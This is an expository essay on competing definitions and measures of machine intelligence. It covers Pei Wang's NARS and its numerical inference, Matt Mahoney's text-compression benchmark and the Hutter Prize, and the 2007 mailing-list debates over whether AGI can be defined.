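A single probability would not show this difference. A system that has seen 3 of 4 birds fly and one that has seen 750 of 1,000 fly both have a frequency of 0.75. If each then sees a penguin, which cannot fly, the first system's frequency drops to 0.6 and the second's to only 0.749. Confidence measures how stable a frequency will be when new evidence arrives.

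### One inference with numbers

Suppose NARS has seen 3 of 4 birds fly and has checked 9 geese, all of which were birds. With *k* = 1, it holds two beliefs:

- birds fly: *f* = 0.75, *c* = 0.80
- geese are birds: *f* = 1, *c* = 0.90

It has never seen a goose fly, but it can deduce something about geese by chaining the two beliefs. In the current version of the logic, the rule for deduction is

*f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂

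*c* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *c*₁ × *c*₂

NARS concludes that geese fly, with a frequency of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and a confidence of 0.75 × 1 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.54, which is lower than the confidence of either premise.

Later it watches four geese, and all of them fly. That evidence alone gives *f* = 1 and *c* = 0.80. To combine it with the deduction, NARS turns each confidence back into an amount of evidence, using *n* = *kc*/(1 − *c*). The deduction is worth 0.54/0.46 = 1.17 observations, of which 0.75 × 1.17 = 0.88 are in favour. Adding the four geese gives 4.88 in favour out of 5.17:

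*f* = 4.88/5.17 = 0.94

*c* = 5.17/6.17 = 0.84

If the next five geese have clipped wings and can't fly, the totals become 4.88 out of 10.17. The frequency falls to 0.48 and the confidence rises to 0.91, so the system now has stronger evidence that some geese fly and others don't. It may add evidence this way only if the two sources don't share observations, since otherwise it would count some twice.

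The logic also allows weaker inferences. If geese fly and geese are birds, NARS can conclude by induction that birds fly. With *k* = 1, such an induction can never have a confidence above 0.5, so it counts for no more than one direct observation. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) describes the product of strength and confidence as a rough estimate of how reliable or useful a statement is. The paper compares NARS with Probabilistic Logic Networks, the reasoning method in Goertzel's OpenCog, and finds that the two often give similar products when little is known about how common each category is. Although Wang insists that his numbers are not probabilities, this result suggests that a different definition of intelligence can lead to nearly the same arithmetic.

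### Sharing attention

A reasoning system could go on drawing conclusions from its beliefs forever, but NARS has many tasks, and more keep arriving. It therefore gives each task a priority, based on experience, and uses these priorities to divide its computing time. In a simplified case, a robot has time for 100 inference steps and has three tasks with priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the tasks get 60, 30 and 10 steps. If a smoke alarm goes off halfway through, the new task takes most of the remaining steps, and the robot answers the others with whatever it has worked out by then.

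Experience also determines which beliefs NARS uses for a task. If somebody asks it the same question a week later, it may reason differently and give a different answer. Wang argues that attention, forgetting and association result from this one mechanism. He also reports that NARS makes several errors that psychologists call biases, and defends them as unavoidable for any system that must adapt under these conditions.

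Wang's definition rules out fixed beliefs, unlimited search and a separate program for each problem, but it doesn't rule out a neural network that keeps learning while it works. Wang says only that the definition "naturally suggests" a reasoning system, and he accepts that NARS may not be the only way to satisfy it. In 2019 he criticized deep learning on practical grounds, saying that such systems have trouble learning bit by bit in real time.

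### NARS in 2025 and 2026

Three decades after Wang published the definition, NARS is still a small research programme. In spring 2026 Wang was teaching at Temple University in Philadelphia and had a new book out in Chinese, whose title means "Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation". The bibliography dblp lists papers he wrote with Bowen Xu for the AGI conferences, on how NARS infers causes (2024) and on the sense of space (2025). Two student projects in Temple's AGI course, *CIS 5590.004 / CIS 4360* (2026), were built on NARS. One recommends and explains medical diagnoses, and the other analyses basketball rosters.

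Other people have been trying to make NARS easier to use. The system takes its input in a formal language called Narsese. According to *DriftScript* (2026), NARS has stayed within a community of specialists because Narsese is hard to read and write. The paper introduces a more readable programming language. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a benchmark for translating ordinary language into Narsese, which then runs on OpenNARS for Applications, a version of NARS designed for practical use in real time.

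The benchmark includes a problem only if OpenNARS for Applications answers the translated version correctly. This is a sensible way to check the translations, but it means the benchmark can't show how often NARS reasons correctly, because the builders removed the problems it failed.

### A survey and an argument in print

A 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence, according to Wang. He sorted the main approaches into his five types rather than reviewing each definition.

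Monett and Lewis then joined Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Reykjavik, to edit a discussion of Wang's 2019 article. *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) includes commentaries by Legg, François Chollet, Richard Sutton and many others, with a response from Wang.

Wang's warmest supporter was Thórisson, one of the editors. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he called Wang's definition the most important so far, because new situations always arise in the physical world and nobody can store all the answers beforehand. But he found "adaptation" too loose a word, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He wanted to add that an intelligent system can adapt within any limits that it or somebody else chooses, such as having to wash the dishes before noon or without breaking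 them.

Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had promised a definition of AI but supplied only one of intelligence. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, called Wang's article a thoughtful argument for one particular working definition, but wanted a broader one. Wang's definition uses "insufficient" and "adapt" in special senses, so it is less simple than it looks.

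Legg and Hutter had already rejected resource limits as part of the definition of intelligence in 2007, partly because people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't consider it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. He is right about the tests, but his other objection to AIXI is weaker. He writes that an agent's actions in Hutter's model can change its rewards but not its environment. In that model, however, the environment's responses depend on everything the agent has done. For example, an agent playing chess can change the board, though not the rules.

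Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, preferred the definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". According to *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, whether a system has goals depends partly on who is looking. For example, a householder finds it useful to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, while someone repairing it thinks about its parts and not about a goal. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) reports that Sutton and three colleagues later proposed that maximising total reward may be enough to explain intelligence.

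Wang would exclude the thermostat for both observers, because its responses never change. He also contrasts intelligence with computation, whereas McCarthy's definition makes intelligence a part of computation. This conflict is partly verbal, because Wang uses "computation" to mean a fixed procedure from input to output, while McCarthy seems to mean information processing in general, as opposed to strength or speed of movement. Their real disagreement is about whether intelligence requires results, since a system can meet Wang's definition by trying sensibly and failing.

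Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argued this point most strongly. They agreed that coping with too little knowledge is a key sign of intelligence, but described two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks what it needs. Bees, for example, can navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light or a record of their own movements if another method fails. A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but copes badly with uncertainty, such as a composer who writes superb symphonies but can't reliably get dressed or fed. Crosby and Shevlin suggested that the definition give more weight to the difficulty of a system's tasks and its success at them.

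The composer poses little problem for Wang's definition. No procedure guarantees a great symphony, so the composer is adapting with insufficient knowledge when writing music, even if not when cooking. The expert is harder to account for. Wang can say that the bee has skill, and that intelligence is whatever allows an animal to acquire new skill. This is consistent, but it has the awkward implication that a doctor who has learned so much that no patient is puzzling would be using less intelligence than a confused student.

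### Measuring progress without counting successes

If a definition of intelligence doesn't count success, researchers need another way to tell whether their work is making progress. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that deliberate progress requires a definition that lets researchers compare two systems with each other and with people. Wang had told the AGI list in 2007 that it was "too early" for numerical measurement, and he gave a fuller answer in 2022.

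Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, separates a system's score at time *t*, S(*t*), from the rate at which the score changes, S′(*t*). (S here is a test score, not the internal states above.) He calls the score skill and the rate intelligence. If one program scores 90 before and after ten hours of practice, its rate is zero. If another goes from 20 to 60 in the same time, its rate is 4 points an hour, and Wang would call it more intelligent despite its lower score. Ordinary software has a constant score. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, while NARS is supposed to keep adapting at a roughly steady rate for as long as it runs.

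Wang compares this with the original IQ, which divided a child's mental age by the child's real age. An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. The quotient reflects how fast the child has learned, because children start from roughly the same place. Computer systems start from different places, so a high score may only mean that a programmer put the answers in.

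This is a good reason not to judge a machine by one score. But calculating S′ requires measuring S, which is success at tasks. The measure also conflicts with Wang's definition, because a reasonable adjustment that turns out badly counts as adaptation but lowers the rate. Someone also has to choose the tasks and decide how many points each is worth. Going from 90 to 95 may take far more learning than going from 20 to 60 if the last few tasks are the hard ones. And a finite system can't gain points forever on a fixed set of tasks, so a steady rate can be only a rough description of NARS.

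To express a system's intelligence as a single number, Wang suggests ranking it against comparable systems. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a system more intelligent than *m* of *n* comparable systems has a degree of intelligence of *m*/*n*. A rank can't show whether the whole field is advancing. If every version of NARS learned twice as fast next year, all their ranks would stay the same. The same book defines intelligence as an ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources, which is much closer to the definitions Wang criticises.

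He also proposes judging versions of NARS by their design. Other things being equal, a version is more intelligent if it has a richer language, more rules of inference or more senses, or if it uses its time and memory more efficiently. But more rules also give the system more options to consider at every step, which may slow it down. Wang accepts that theory can't settle some of these questions and that they will need practical tests.

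These criteria weaken his case against superintelligence. In 2019 he wrote that nobody can usefully discuss a machine that improves its own intelligence until "improving intelligence" has a reasonably clear meaning. By 2022 he had supplied that meaning. By his account, a program that found a more efficient way to manage its own memory would be improving its intelligence. Wang also expects people to understand any intelligent machine because they will have built it on principles they already know, but knowing the principles of a chess program doesn't let its programmer predict its moves.

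Wang thinks comparisons between systems built on very different definitions are meaningless, and he applies this to milestones and benchmarks as well. This view protects NARS from unfair comparison with programs designed for a single task, but it also means that no success elsewhere, however general, has to count against his approach. Testers could run a fairer contest under Wang's own conditions by giving NARS and a different kind of learning system the same unfamiliar tasks, computing power and deadlines, and seeing which improved more. In 2020, Crosby and Shevlin pointed to early work of this sort, in which researchers had begun to test learning programs in finite, open and real-time settings.

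## Matt Mahoney: predicting and compressing text

Wang told the AGI list in 2007 that it was too early to measure intelligence with numbers, but Matt Mahoney had been proposing a numerical measure since 1999. He argued that building a machine that predicts text as well as people do would solve AI, at least for written language. He proposed measuring progress by how small the machine could make a large text file by compressing it.

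### Why prediction and compression are the same task

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and longer codes to unlikely text. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability *p*, the ideal code for that symbol has a length of

log₂(1/*p*) bits

A symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode. A symbol with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 90% takes only about 0.15 bits.

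No single symbol can have a code 0.15 bits long, but arithmetic coding avoids this limit by coding the whole message at once. Suppose the predictor gives the three letters of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and keeps the half that belongs to the first letter. It then keeps a quarter of that half for the second letter, and half of what remains for the third. The final slice has a width of 1/16, and naming a number inside it takes about 4 bits: 1 for the first letter, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The decompressor runs the same predictor, finds which letter's slice contains the number at each step, and so recovers the letters one by one.

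A compressor can also be used to predict text, by adding each possible next letter and measuring how much the compressed file grows. If "d" adds 1 bit and "s" adds 4, the compressor in effect gives "d" eight times the probability of "s". *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) showed that even gzip, an ordinary file compressor, can generate new data this way.

Researchers usually report the average number of bits needed to encode each character, and a lower score is better. A score of 1 means the predictor typically gave the correct next character a probability of about one half.

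### The argument from the Turing test

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, a short conference paper from 1999, Mahoney argued that ideal text compression is harder than passing the Turing test. He described the test with three probability distributions. L gives the chance of each answer from the human contestant, M the chance of each answer from the machine, and J the chance the judge expects of a human. The judge picks the machine as the human if its answers are less surprising on average:

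H_J(M) < H_J(L), where H_J(M) = sum over answers *x* of M(*x*) × log₂(1/J(*x*))

Suppose the judge asks what colour roses are. People say "red" 70% of the time and "pink" 30% of the time, and the judge knows this. A human's answers have an average surprise of 0.88 bits. A machine that always says "red" averages only 0.51 bits, so it wins even though it doesn't answer as people do. It would fail as a compressor, because it gives "pink" a probability of zero and so has no code for it. The best compressor matches the human distribution exactly.

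This example depends on a rather simple judge. One who asked the same question ten times would notice that the machine never said "pink".

Mahoney gave a more direct argument in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, an essay he was still updating in 2009. Suppose a machine can compute the probability P of any string of text that people might write. It can then work out how likely a person is to give the answer *a* to the question *q*:

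P(*a* given *q*) = P(*q* followed by *a*) / P(*q*)

If a question has a probability of one in a million, and the same question followed by "blue" has a probability of one in two million, then "blue" is the answer half the time. A machine that chose its answers with these probabilities would be indistinguishable from a person.

Mahoney assumed that the judge and the human contestant use the same distribution P when they speak, and that the judge also uses P to decide which answers seem wrong. He argued that dropping either assumption helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ, or who overlooks odd answers, is easier to satisfy.

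The argument also depends on two assumptions that are harder to accept. The first is that P covers conversations, whereas the text Mahoney chose for his benchmark comes from an encyclopedia. The second is that the compression is ideal. Two imperfect compressors can have the same average score even if one is good at predicting punctuation and the other at predicting the answers to questions, so a good score doesn't guarantee good answers.

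Mahoney had some evidence that better scores came with more knowledge of language. In 1999 he tested seven compressors on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, after reducing both to 26 letters and a space. The best compressed them to 1.86 and 1.94 bits per character. He then swapped phrases, whole words, or letters within words. Compression generally worsened more for the better compressors, so they had been making more use of spelling, grammar and meaning.

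### One gigabyte at one bit per character

On 18 April 2007 Mahoney told the AGI list that by AGI he meant an operating system for a personal computer that could do whatever a human assistant does, at least as fast and as accurately. A user could ask it to write a research paper, find consulting work, or look at five sides of a scrambled Rubik's cube and display the sixth.

His test for language was to compress 1 GB of text without loss to about 1 bit per character, or 125 MB. The size of the decompressor counted towards the total, so any knowledge the programmer built in helped only if it shrank the compressed text by more than it enlarged the decompressor. Compression had no time limit, and decompression could take up to 20 years.

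He chose a gigabyte because he thought a person takes in about that much language between infancy and adulthood. With more text, he argued, a program could make up for slow learning by brute force. His example was a Google model that counted five-word sequences in 10 TB of text. With enough text, a program can often look up how many times others have written a sentence, without needing the human ability to judge sentences it has never seen.

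The target of 1 bit per character came from experiments on people. In the mid-twentieth century Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Later researchers had people bet on the next letter and got an upper limit of 1.3. Mahoney thought this was too high, because people overestimate the chance of rare events. He simulated Shannon's game with models whose true score he knew, and settled on about 1 bit per character.

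These figures are for text without capitals or punctuation, which Mahoney estimated add about 0.25 bits per character. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how well people predict the Wikipedia text in his benchmark. The 125 MB target was therefore a rough guess at human performance.

Mahoney also proposed a video test, but its figures are inconsistent. He allowed 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day over 20 years, which comes to about 525 MB, yet he set the limit at 800 MB, roughly the result for 24 hours a day.

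### The replies on the list

Mark Waser accepted that compressing knowledge might be mostly equivalent to AI, but objected to compressing text. He argued that the same fact can be worded in a huge number of ways, and a system that understands the fact doesn't need to reproduce the exact wording. Mahoney answered that storing the wording takes little space. If there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence, recording which one the author chose takes about 10 bits, and every contestant has to store those bits.

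Waser replied that the 10 bits were irrelevant, because a program needs far more knowledge to handle all possible wordings than the meaning. Mahoney pointed out that existing statistical models already reproduced exact wording, and challenged Waser to find a 100-character sentence with 2⁵⁰ wordings. At 1 bit per character, such a sentence carries 100 bits, so the choice of wording would account for half of the information only if there were 2⁵⁰ possible wordings.

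Mahoney had the stronger argument. A language model learns facts and ways of expressing them in the same network, without separate machinery for each. But Waser had noticed a real weakness in the score, since understanding may affect only a small part of it. Suppose a program learns to follow an argument from one paragraph to the next, and this saves 20 bits in each of 1,000 places, or 2.5 KB in total. A 1% reduction in a 110 MB file is 1.1 MB, over 400 times as much.

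David Clark argued that compression and understanding are different things. If a computer stores a book and someone refers to it by title a million times, the compression is enormous, but Clark asked where the intelligence was. Counting the decompressor's size answers this example, because the total would then include the book. His harder question was whether people with unlimited storage, who never needed to compress anything, would still be intelligent because of their understanding.

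Mahoney asked in response what "understanding" means in a computer. Clark compared it to finding the slope and intercept of the line through a set of points, and Mahoney replied, "Now you are talking about compression." If 1,000 points lie on the line *y* = 3*x* + 2, one can store only the *x* values and the rule. This also answers the question about unlimited storage. A person who never needed to save space would still know the rule, and a compression test would still detect it.

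Clark also thought it unfair to set a machine a test that no human can pass, since people can't compress files in their heads. Mahoney explained that a decompressor must repeat the compressor's predictions exactly, and neurons are too noisy for that. A computer can repeat any calculation, so the only hard part is making good predictions.

Goertzel did not object to "awesome compression abilities" as a test for advanced AGI, but he wrote that improving current compressors step by step was like "trying to reach the moon by incrementally improving current pogo sticks", and that a different sort of architecture was necessary. Mahoney had already conceded in the same thread that the existing models had the grammar of a two- or three-year-old, but said there was nothing better. In his essay he wrote that nobody knew whether the benchmark would lead to AI. Matching human prediction would solve the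 problem of building a language model, but making the model useful for a particular purpose would be a separate job.

### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Marcus Hutter funded a €50,000 prize, open to anyone, for compressing Wikipedia, an idea Jim Bowery had suggested. Hutter's interest came from his theory of AIXI, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Entrants at first had to compress 100 MB of Wikipedia further than one of Mahoney's programs had. In 2020 Hutter increased both the file and the fund tenfold, to 1 GB and €500,000.

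An entry that is *x*% smaller than the record earns *x*% of the fund, and the smallest improvement that earns an award is 1%. An entry's size includes both the compressed file and the software. Programs may use one processor core, less than 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours, but not graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most neural networks run.

In mid-2026 the record was still 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per character, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 and received €7,950. The eight awards since 2006 total less than €40,000. More entries were on the way in 2026, including *cmix-obias*, which builds on Orav and Knoll's program.

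That program, *fx2-cmix*, is one of a family of programs that run many small predictors side by side. One predictor might use the last three letters, another the last two words, and another the position in a table. A mixer combines their predictions and keeps adjusting the weight of each. Orav and Knoll added a dictionary, some simple grammar processing, and a better order for the articles.

By July 2019, a program had beaten Mahoney's target of 125 MB by compressing the full gigabyte to 117 MB. A variant of the program that won the prize in May 2007, a month after his post, compresses it to 132 MB, within 6% of the target. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of answers to common questions, predicts that most people would call a program AGI if it compressed this file better than a human could. Nobody calls fx2-cmix AGI, and it can do none of the work of Mahoney's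 imagined assistant.

Mahoney's defenders can reply that the record may not have reached human level yet. About a quarter of the file is links, tables and other markup, which is easier to predict than prose. If the markup takes 0.4 bits per character, for example, the prose in the record entry still takes about 1.05. Hutter's page also gives 75 MB as a possible human score, based on Shannon's lower figure of 0.6. This reply is reasonable, but it means the test has no agreed pass mark.

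Fraser (2026), a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, argued in the talk *The Hutter Prize* that modelling the deeper meaning of a text takes more space than it saves. The winning programs exploit Wikipedia's formatting and conventions, and nobody knows how much of their success comes from grammar or meaning. Fraser ended by asking whether a program that compresses text better is more intelligent.

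### Why large neural networks can't win

Without the rule about software, a contestant could hide the whole file inside the decompressor and submit an empty archive. But the rule also excludes large trained networks. At two bytes per parameter (a number adjusted in training), a network with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB, which is 14 times the size of the original file. An entry that included it would lose even if the network predicted every character perfectly.

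*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* shows that if one model is 1 TB bigger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte, it makes up for its extra size only after compressing about 800 TB of text. The essay proposes training systems on today's Wikipedia and testing them on future edits, which nobody can memorise because they don't exist yet. That would prevent cheating without penalising size, but it would abandon Mahoney's limit on training data.

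A network can get round the rule by learning as it goes. The compressor starts with an untrained network, predicts a piece of text, encodes it, and then trains the network on that piece before moving on. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network, recovers the piece, and trains in exactly the same way. The two networks stay identical, so nobody has to send the trained parameters.

This method works well, but it is slow. Mahoney also runs the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same gigabyte but has no prize money and looser limits. When he updated it in March 2026, the leader was nncp, at 107.3 MB including its software. It is a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. In September Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, reached 105.4 MB with another Transformer, which starts from a small trained network that takes up 4.33 MB of the total. Downing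 (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that it needs two of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for about a week. By late November a dozen hybrid programs, none relying on a neural network alone, could beat tufazip's score.

### Language models without the data limit

Large language models learn by minimising the quantity that Mahoney wanted to measure. Greene points out in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) that the error score used in their initial training is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the pieces of text. Reducing this score therefore reduces the number of bits the model would need to encode the text. Unlike Mahoney's test, the score doesn't include the size of the model, and the text isn't limited to a gigabyte.

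Without these limits, the models predict text far better. In *LLMZip* (2023), researchers at Texas A&M University used Meta's LLaMA-7B to predict 1 MB of simplified Wikipedia text and estimated that encoding it would take 0.709 bits per character. The text had only letters and spaces, as in Shannon's experiments, so the result can be compared directly with Mahoney's estimate of about 1 bit per character for people. But Meta had trained LLaMA on several terabytes of text that included Wikipedia, so the training data probably contained some of these passages.

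Memory is only part of the explanation, though. In February 2026, a compressor built on a small language model (about 500 MB of parameters) reduced a document published after the model's training ended to 0.72 bits per byte.

| Program | Text | Bits per character | Software and model counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of the May 2007 prize winner | 1 GB of Wikipedia | 1.06 | Yes |
| fx2-cmix | 1 GB of Wikipedia | 0.89 | Yes |
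| nncp | 1 GB of Wikipedia | 0.86 | Yes |
| tufazip | 1 GB of Wikipedia | 0.84 | Yes |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 MB of simplified Wikipedia | 0.71 | No |

What a model learns from text can also help it compress other kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. It compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. These figures exclude Chinchilla itself, which would take up about 140 GB.

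The best evidence for Mahoney's general idea comes from comparing language models. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues measured how well various models compressed text from outside sources. The models that compressed better also had higher average scores on tests of knowledge and skill, and the relationship was close to linear. This finding applies to language models trained in roughly the same way, and doesn't extend to fx2-cmix, which compresses well but can't answer the test questions.

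### Did the compression contests influence the builders?

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* judges that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after 20 years, and that its most lasting contribution may be its two Wikipedia files, which other researchers use as convenient test data.

Some prominent AI developers came to explain their work in terms of compression. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) cites two examples from 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data works, and Jack Rae, who had led work on language models at DeepMind, linked compression to the ability to generalise. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) traces the idea of compressing data with a language model to research on text compression.

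But both explanations came three years after GPT-3, so they don't show that the idea guided the early models. The builders also had another source for it. Shannon had connected prediction with code length by 1951, and speech recognition researchers were judging language models by an equivalent measure in the 1990s, as Mahoney noted. The clearest personal link is Hutter, who joined DeepMind and co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, but that paper studied a model that already existed.

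### Which parts of the claim held up

In 2009 Mahoney called it an open question whether unlabelled text would be enough to learn a language model. He thought it probably would, because a blind person can learn from other people that the sky is blue, and any knowledge that a written test can detect should be available in writing. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, have mostly proved him right. As he expected, making them useful was a separate job, and their developers trained them further to follow instructions and solve problems.

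Mahoney was wrong to treat 1 bit per character as a sign of AGI. Programs have gone well below that score on a gigabyte of text without becoming anything like the assistant he described. The data limit also hid the advantage of transformers, the method that eventually worked. In March 2026 nncp, which uses a transformer, led the best program of the older kind by less than 1% on Mahoney's benchmark. Transformers pulled far ahead only when engineers gave them thousands of times more text and much larger networks, which Mahoney had ruled out as brute force.

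Goertzel's pogo stick comparison was therefore about half right. General language ability came from a different architecture, not from the contest's small improvements. But the people who built that architecture succeeded by steadily reducing the same prediction error the contestants were working on, with far more data and computing power.

The data limit still matters because it measures how much a system can learn from the amount of language a person encounters. People remain far ahead by that standard, since a child learns to talk, argue and follow a story from much less language than any large language model has used.

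## The 2007 dispute over whether intelligence can or need be defined

In April 2007, the month Mahoney described his compression target to the AGI list, members of the Singularity list began arguing about whether AGI needed a definition. On 24 April Joshua Fox asked AGI builders there what evidence they had that their designs would work. He suggested two kinds an inventor might have before finishing an invention: a simple mathematical theory that experiments had confirmed, or tests of components and crude prototypes.

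Goertzel answered that he had no proof that Novamente's design would work. He had stated some mathematical conjectures that would imply it if they were true, but proving them would be a big job, and he preferred to build the system and see. He pointed out that the Wright brothers hadn't proved their aeroplane would fly before they built it.

Mahoney had suggested that the bottleneck was defining AGI. Goertzel called this "a red herring", because it is hard to define any everyday word rigorously. People could argue for hours about the difference between a cup and a bowl, or between flying, leaping and floating in space.

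Mike Tintner strongly disagreed. He wanted a definition that set a concrete challenge, as the Turing test does, even if it wasn't perfect. He thought people would take a project more seriously if it had a clear definition, and said the lack of one on Goertzel's site had immediately made him doubtful. He had just made a similar complaint about Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who, Tintner thought, had talked about the problem for decades but only "waved at it".

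Tintner offered his own rough definition. An AGI starts with an incomplete idea of how to reach its goal, finds ways around unfamiliar obstacles, and adds to its own rules or breaks them as it goes. His example was a robot that learns soccer from a few basic principles and a few games it has watched, invents new passes and kicks, and then learns hockey and basketball in the same way. In case that was too ambitious, he suggested starting with a robot that could learn to run very different kinds of mazes.

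The Wright brothers' example supports Tintner's position more than Goertzel's. They didn't need to decide whether a flying squirrel really flies, but they knew what they wanted their machine to do, and anyone could measure their progress by timing the flights. Their first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and by late 1905 they could stay up for over half an hour. Fox's question also needs a criterion, because nobody can give evidence that a design will work without saying what it would do if it worked. Goertzel soon supplied one, which was that the system earn a degree from an online university, so in practice he and Tintner did not disagree much.

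MIRI later took a position between them. It saw no reason to wait for a precise definition before discussing AGI seriously, since people have never managed to define pornography precisely either, but it thought a term that carries no information is useless. Like Tintner, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls for specific goals. Tintner wanted a specific challenge as a way of reaching AGI, while the paper recommends a variety of specific goals in place of AGI and deliberately avoids defining the term because its meaning is so contested.

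### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore thought that none of the existing definitions of intelligence was worth anything. He explained why in a reply to Goertzel on the Singularity list, and continued the argument on the AGI list, in a thread called "Circular definitions of intelligence". His argument has five steps:

1. Goertzel, Hutter and Legg define intelligence in terms of goals.
2. Nobody can identify a goal objectively. For example, it would take an entire intelligence to say what "getting good grades" means.
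3. "Goal" therefore means whatever an intelligent system would classify as a goal, so the definition is circular. One might as well define intelligence as whatever an intelligent system would classify as intelligence.
4. If the definition instead lets anything count as a goal, it applies to every program that optimises anything whatsoever, which is nothing like the ordinary meaning of "intelligent".
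5. If the definition is purely mathematical, like Hutter's, nobody can tell whether it agrees with the ordinary meaning. Loosemore compared this to defining a unicorn in terms of measure theory, the branch of mathematics that generalises length and volume.

Loosemore made the same complaint about the standard AI textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define the field in terms of agents and goals, an approach they consider more scientific. He called it "sham science". He accepted that a scientific definition can extend a word's everyday meaning ("gravity" once referred only to something that happened on Earth), but insisted that it never makes a mockery of that meaning. On 26 April he announced that he would waste no more time on the subject unless somebody produced a definition that avoided all these traps. Pei Wang, who had been too busy to join in, took up the challenge on 15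 May.

### Wang's answers

On circularity, Wang replied that "goal" is somewhat vague but much simpler and clearer than "intelligence". He agreed that recognising a goal takes intelligence. But he argued that people use intelligence to create all their concepts, so by Loosemore's standard every meaningful definition of intelligence would be circular.

Wang is right about this. People need intelligence to apply a word, but that doesn't make intelligence part of the word's meaning. It takes training to spot a fracture on an X-ray, for example, but "a break in a bone" is not a circular definition of a fracture.

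Loosemore's argument also has less force when a tester sets the goal, because then nobody has to work out what the system's goals are. In a chess tournament, Deep Blue gets a point for a win whether or not winning was its goal. In Legg and Hutter's formula, success is a number, and a program can add up rewards without understanding what they are for. A university can add up grades in the same way. Marking the essays takes intelligence, but that is a fact about how the university measures success, and it doesn't make the definition circular. People still have to choose which goals to include, and they may disagree, but this is a different problem from circularity.

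Wang agreed with Loosemore about the breadth of definitions. He wrote that if all computers are already intelligent, the label "AI" adds nothing to computer science. His own definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, excludes programs that follow a fixed procedure, however well they optimise.

Goertzel, Legg and Hutter have a different defence, because their definitions measure how much intelligence a system has. A program that can only optimise school timetables has a little intelligence by their definitions, and would normally score far below a system that succeeds at many kinds of task. Loosemore's objection therefore works against a definition that mentions only optimisation, but not against one that also requires variety. Their definitions still leave open how high a system must score before people should call it intelligent.

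Wang thought Loosemore had mixed up two complaints about mathematical definitions. He considered it unfair to criticise Hutter's work for being formal, because Hutter makes its relation to computer systems quite clear. Wang himself objected to its assumption of unlimited resources, and he pointed out that an equally formal model could assume finite ones. He also denied that a good definition has to match everyday usage exactly, since researchers need a definition because everyday usage is too messy to guide their work.

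Loosemore's claim that nobody can compare a formal definition with ordinary usage is wrong. Legg and Hutter started from experts' informal definitions, so a reader can check whether their formula keeps the features those experts considered essential. Hibbard's rigged reference computer provides another such comparison. With it, the formula ranks an agent that can only play chess as more intelligent than one that can do everything else, which is a good objection because the ranking conflicts so badly with what people mean by "intelligent". Loosemore would have had a better case complaining that nobody can calculate the exact scores, which makes it hard to compare real systems.

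### Who decides what has a goal?

Loosemore's claim that identifying a goal depends on an observer was easier to defend. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already developed a similar idea, describing two ways of predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the "physical stance" uses the laws of physics and how the thing is made. One who takes the "intentional stance" treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Both can apply to the same object, and people usually choose whichever is more helpful.

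Richard Sutton used this idea to fill a gap in McCarthy's definition of intelligence, in which McCarthy mentioned goals without explaining what it means to have one. In *Mind is About Information*, Sutton (2001) had earlier described purpose as varying the means to reach a fixed end, using an example from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water gets stuck under an upturned jar, but a frog trapped there keeps trying different things until it finds a way round.

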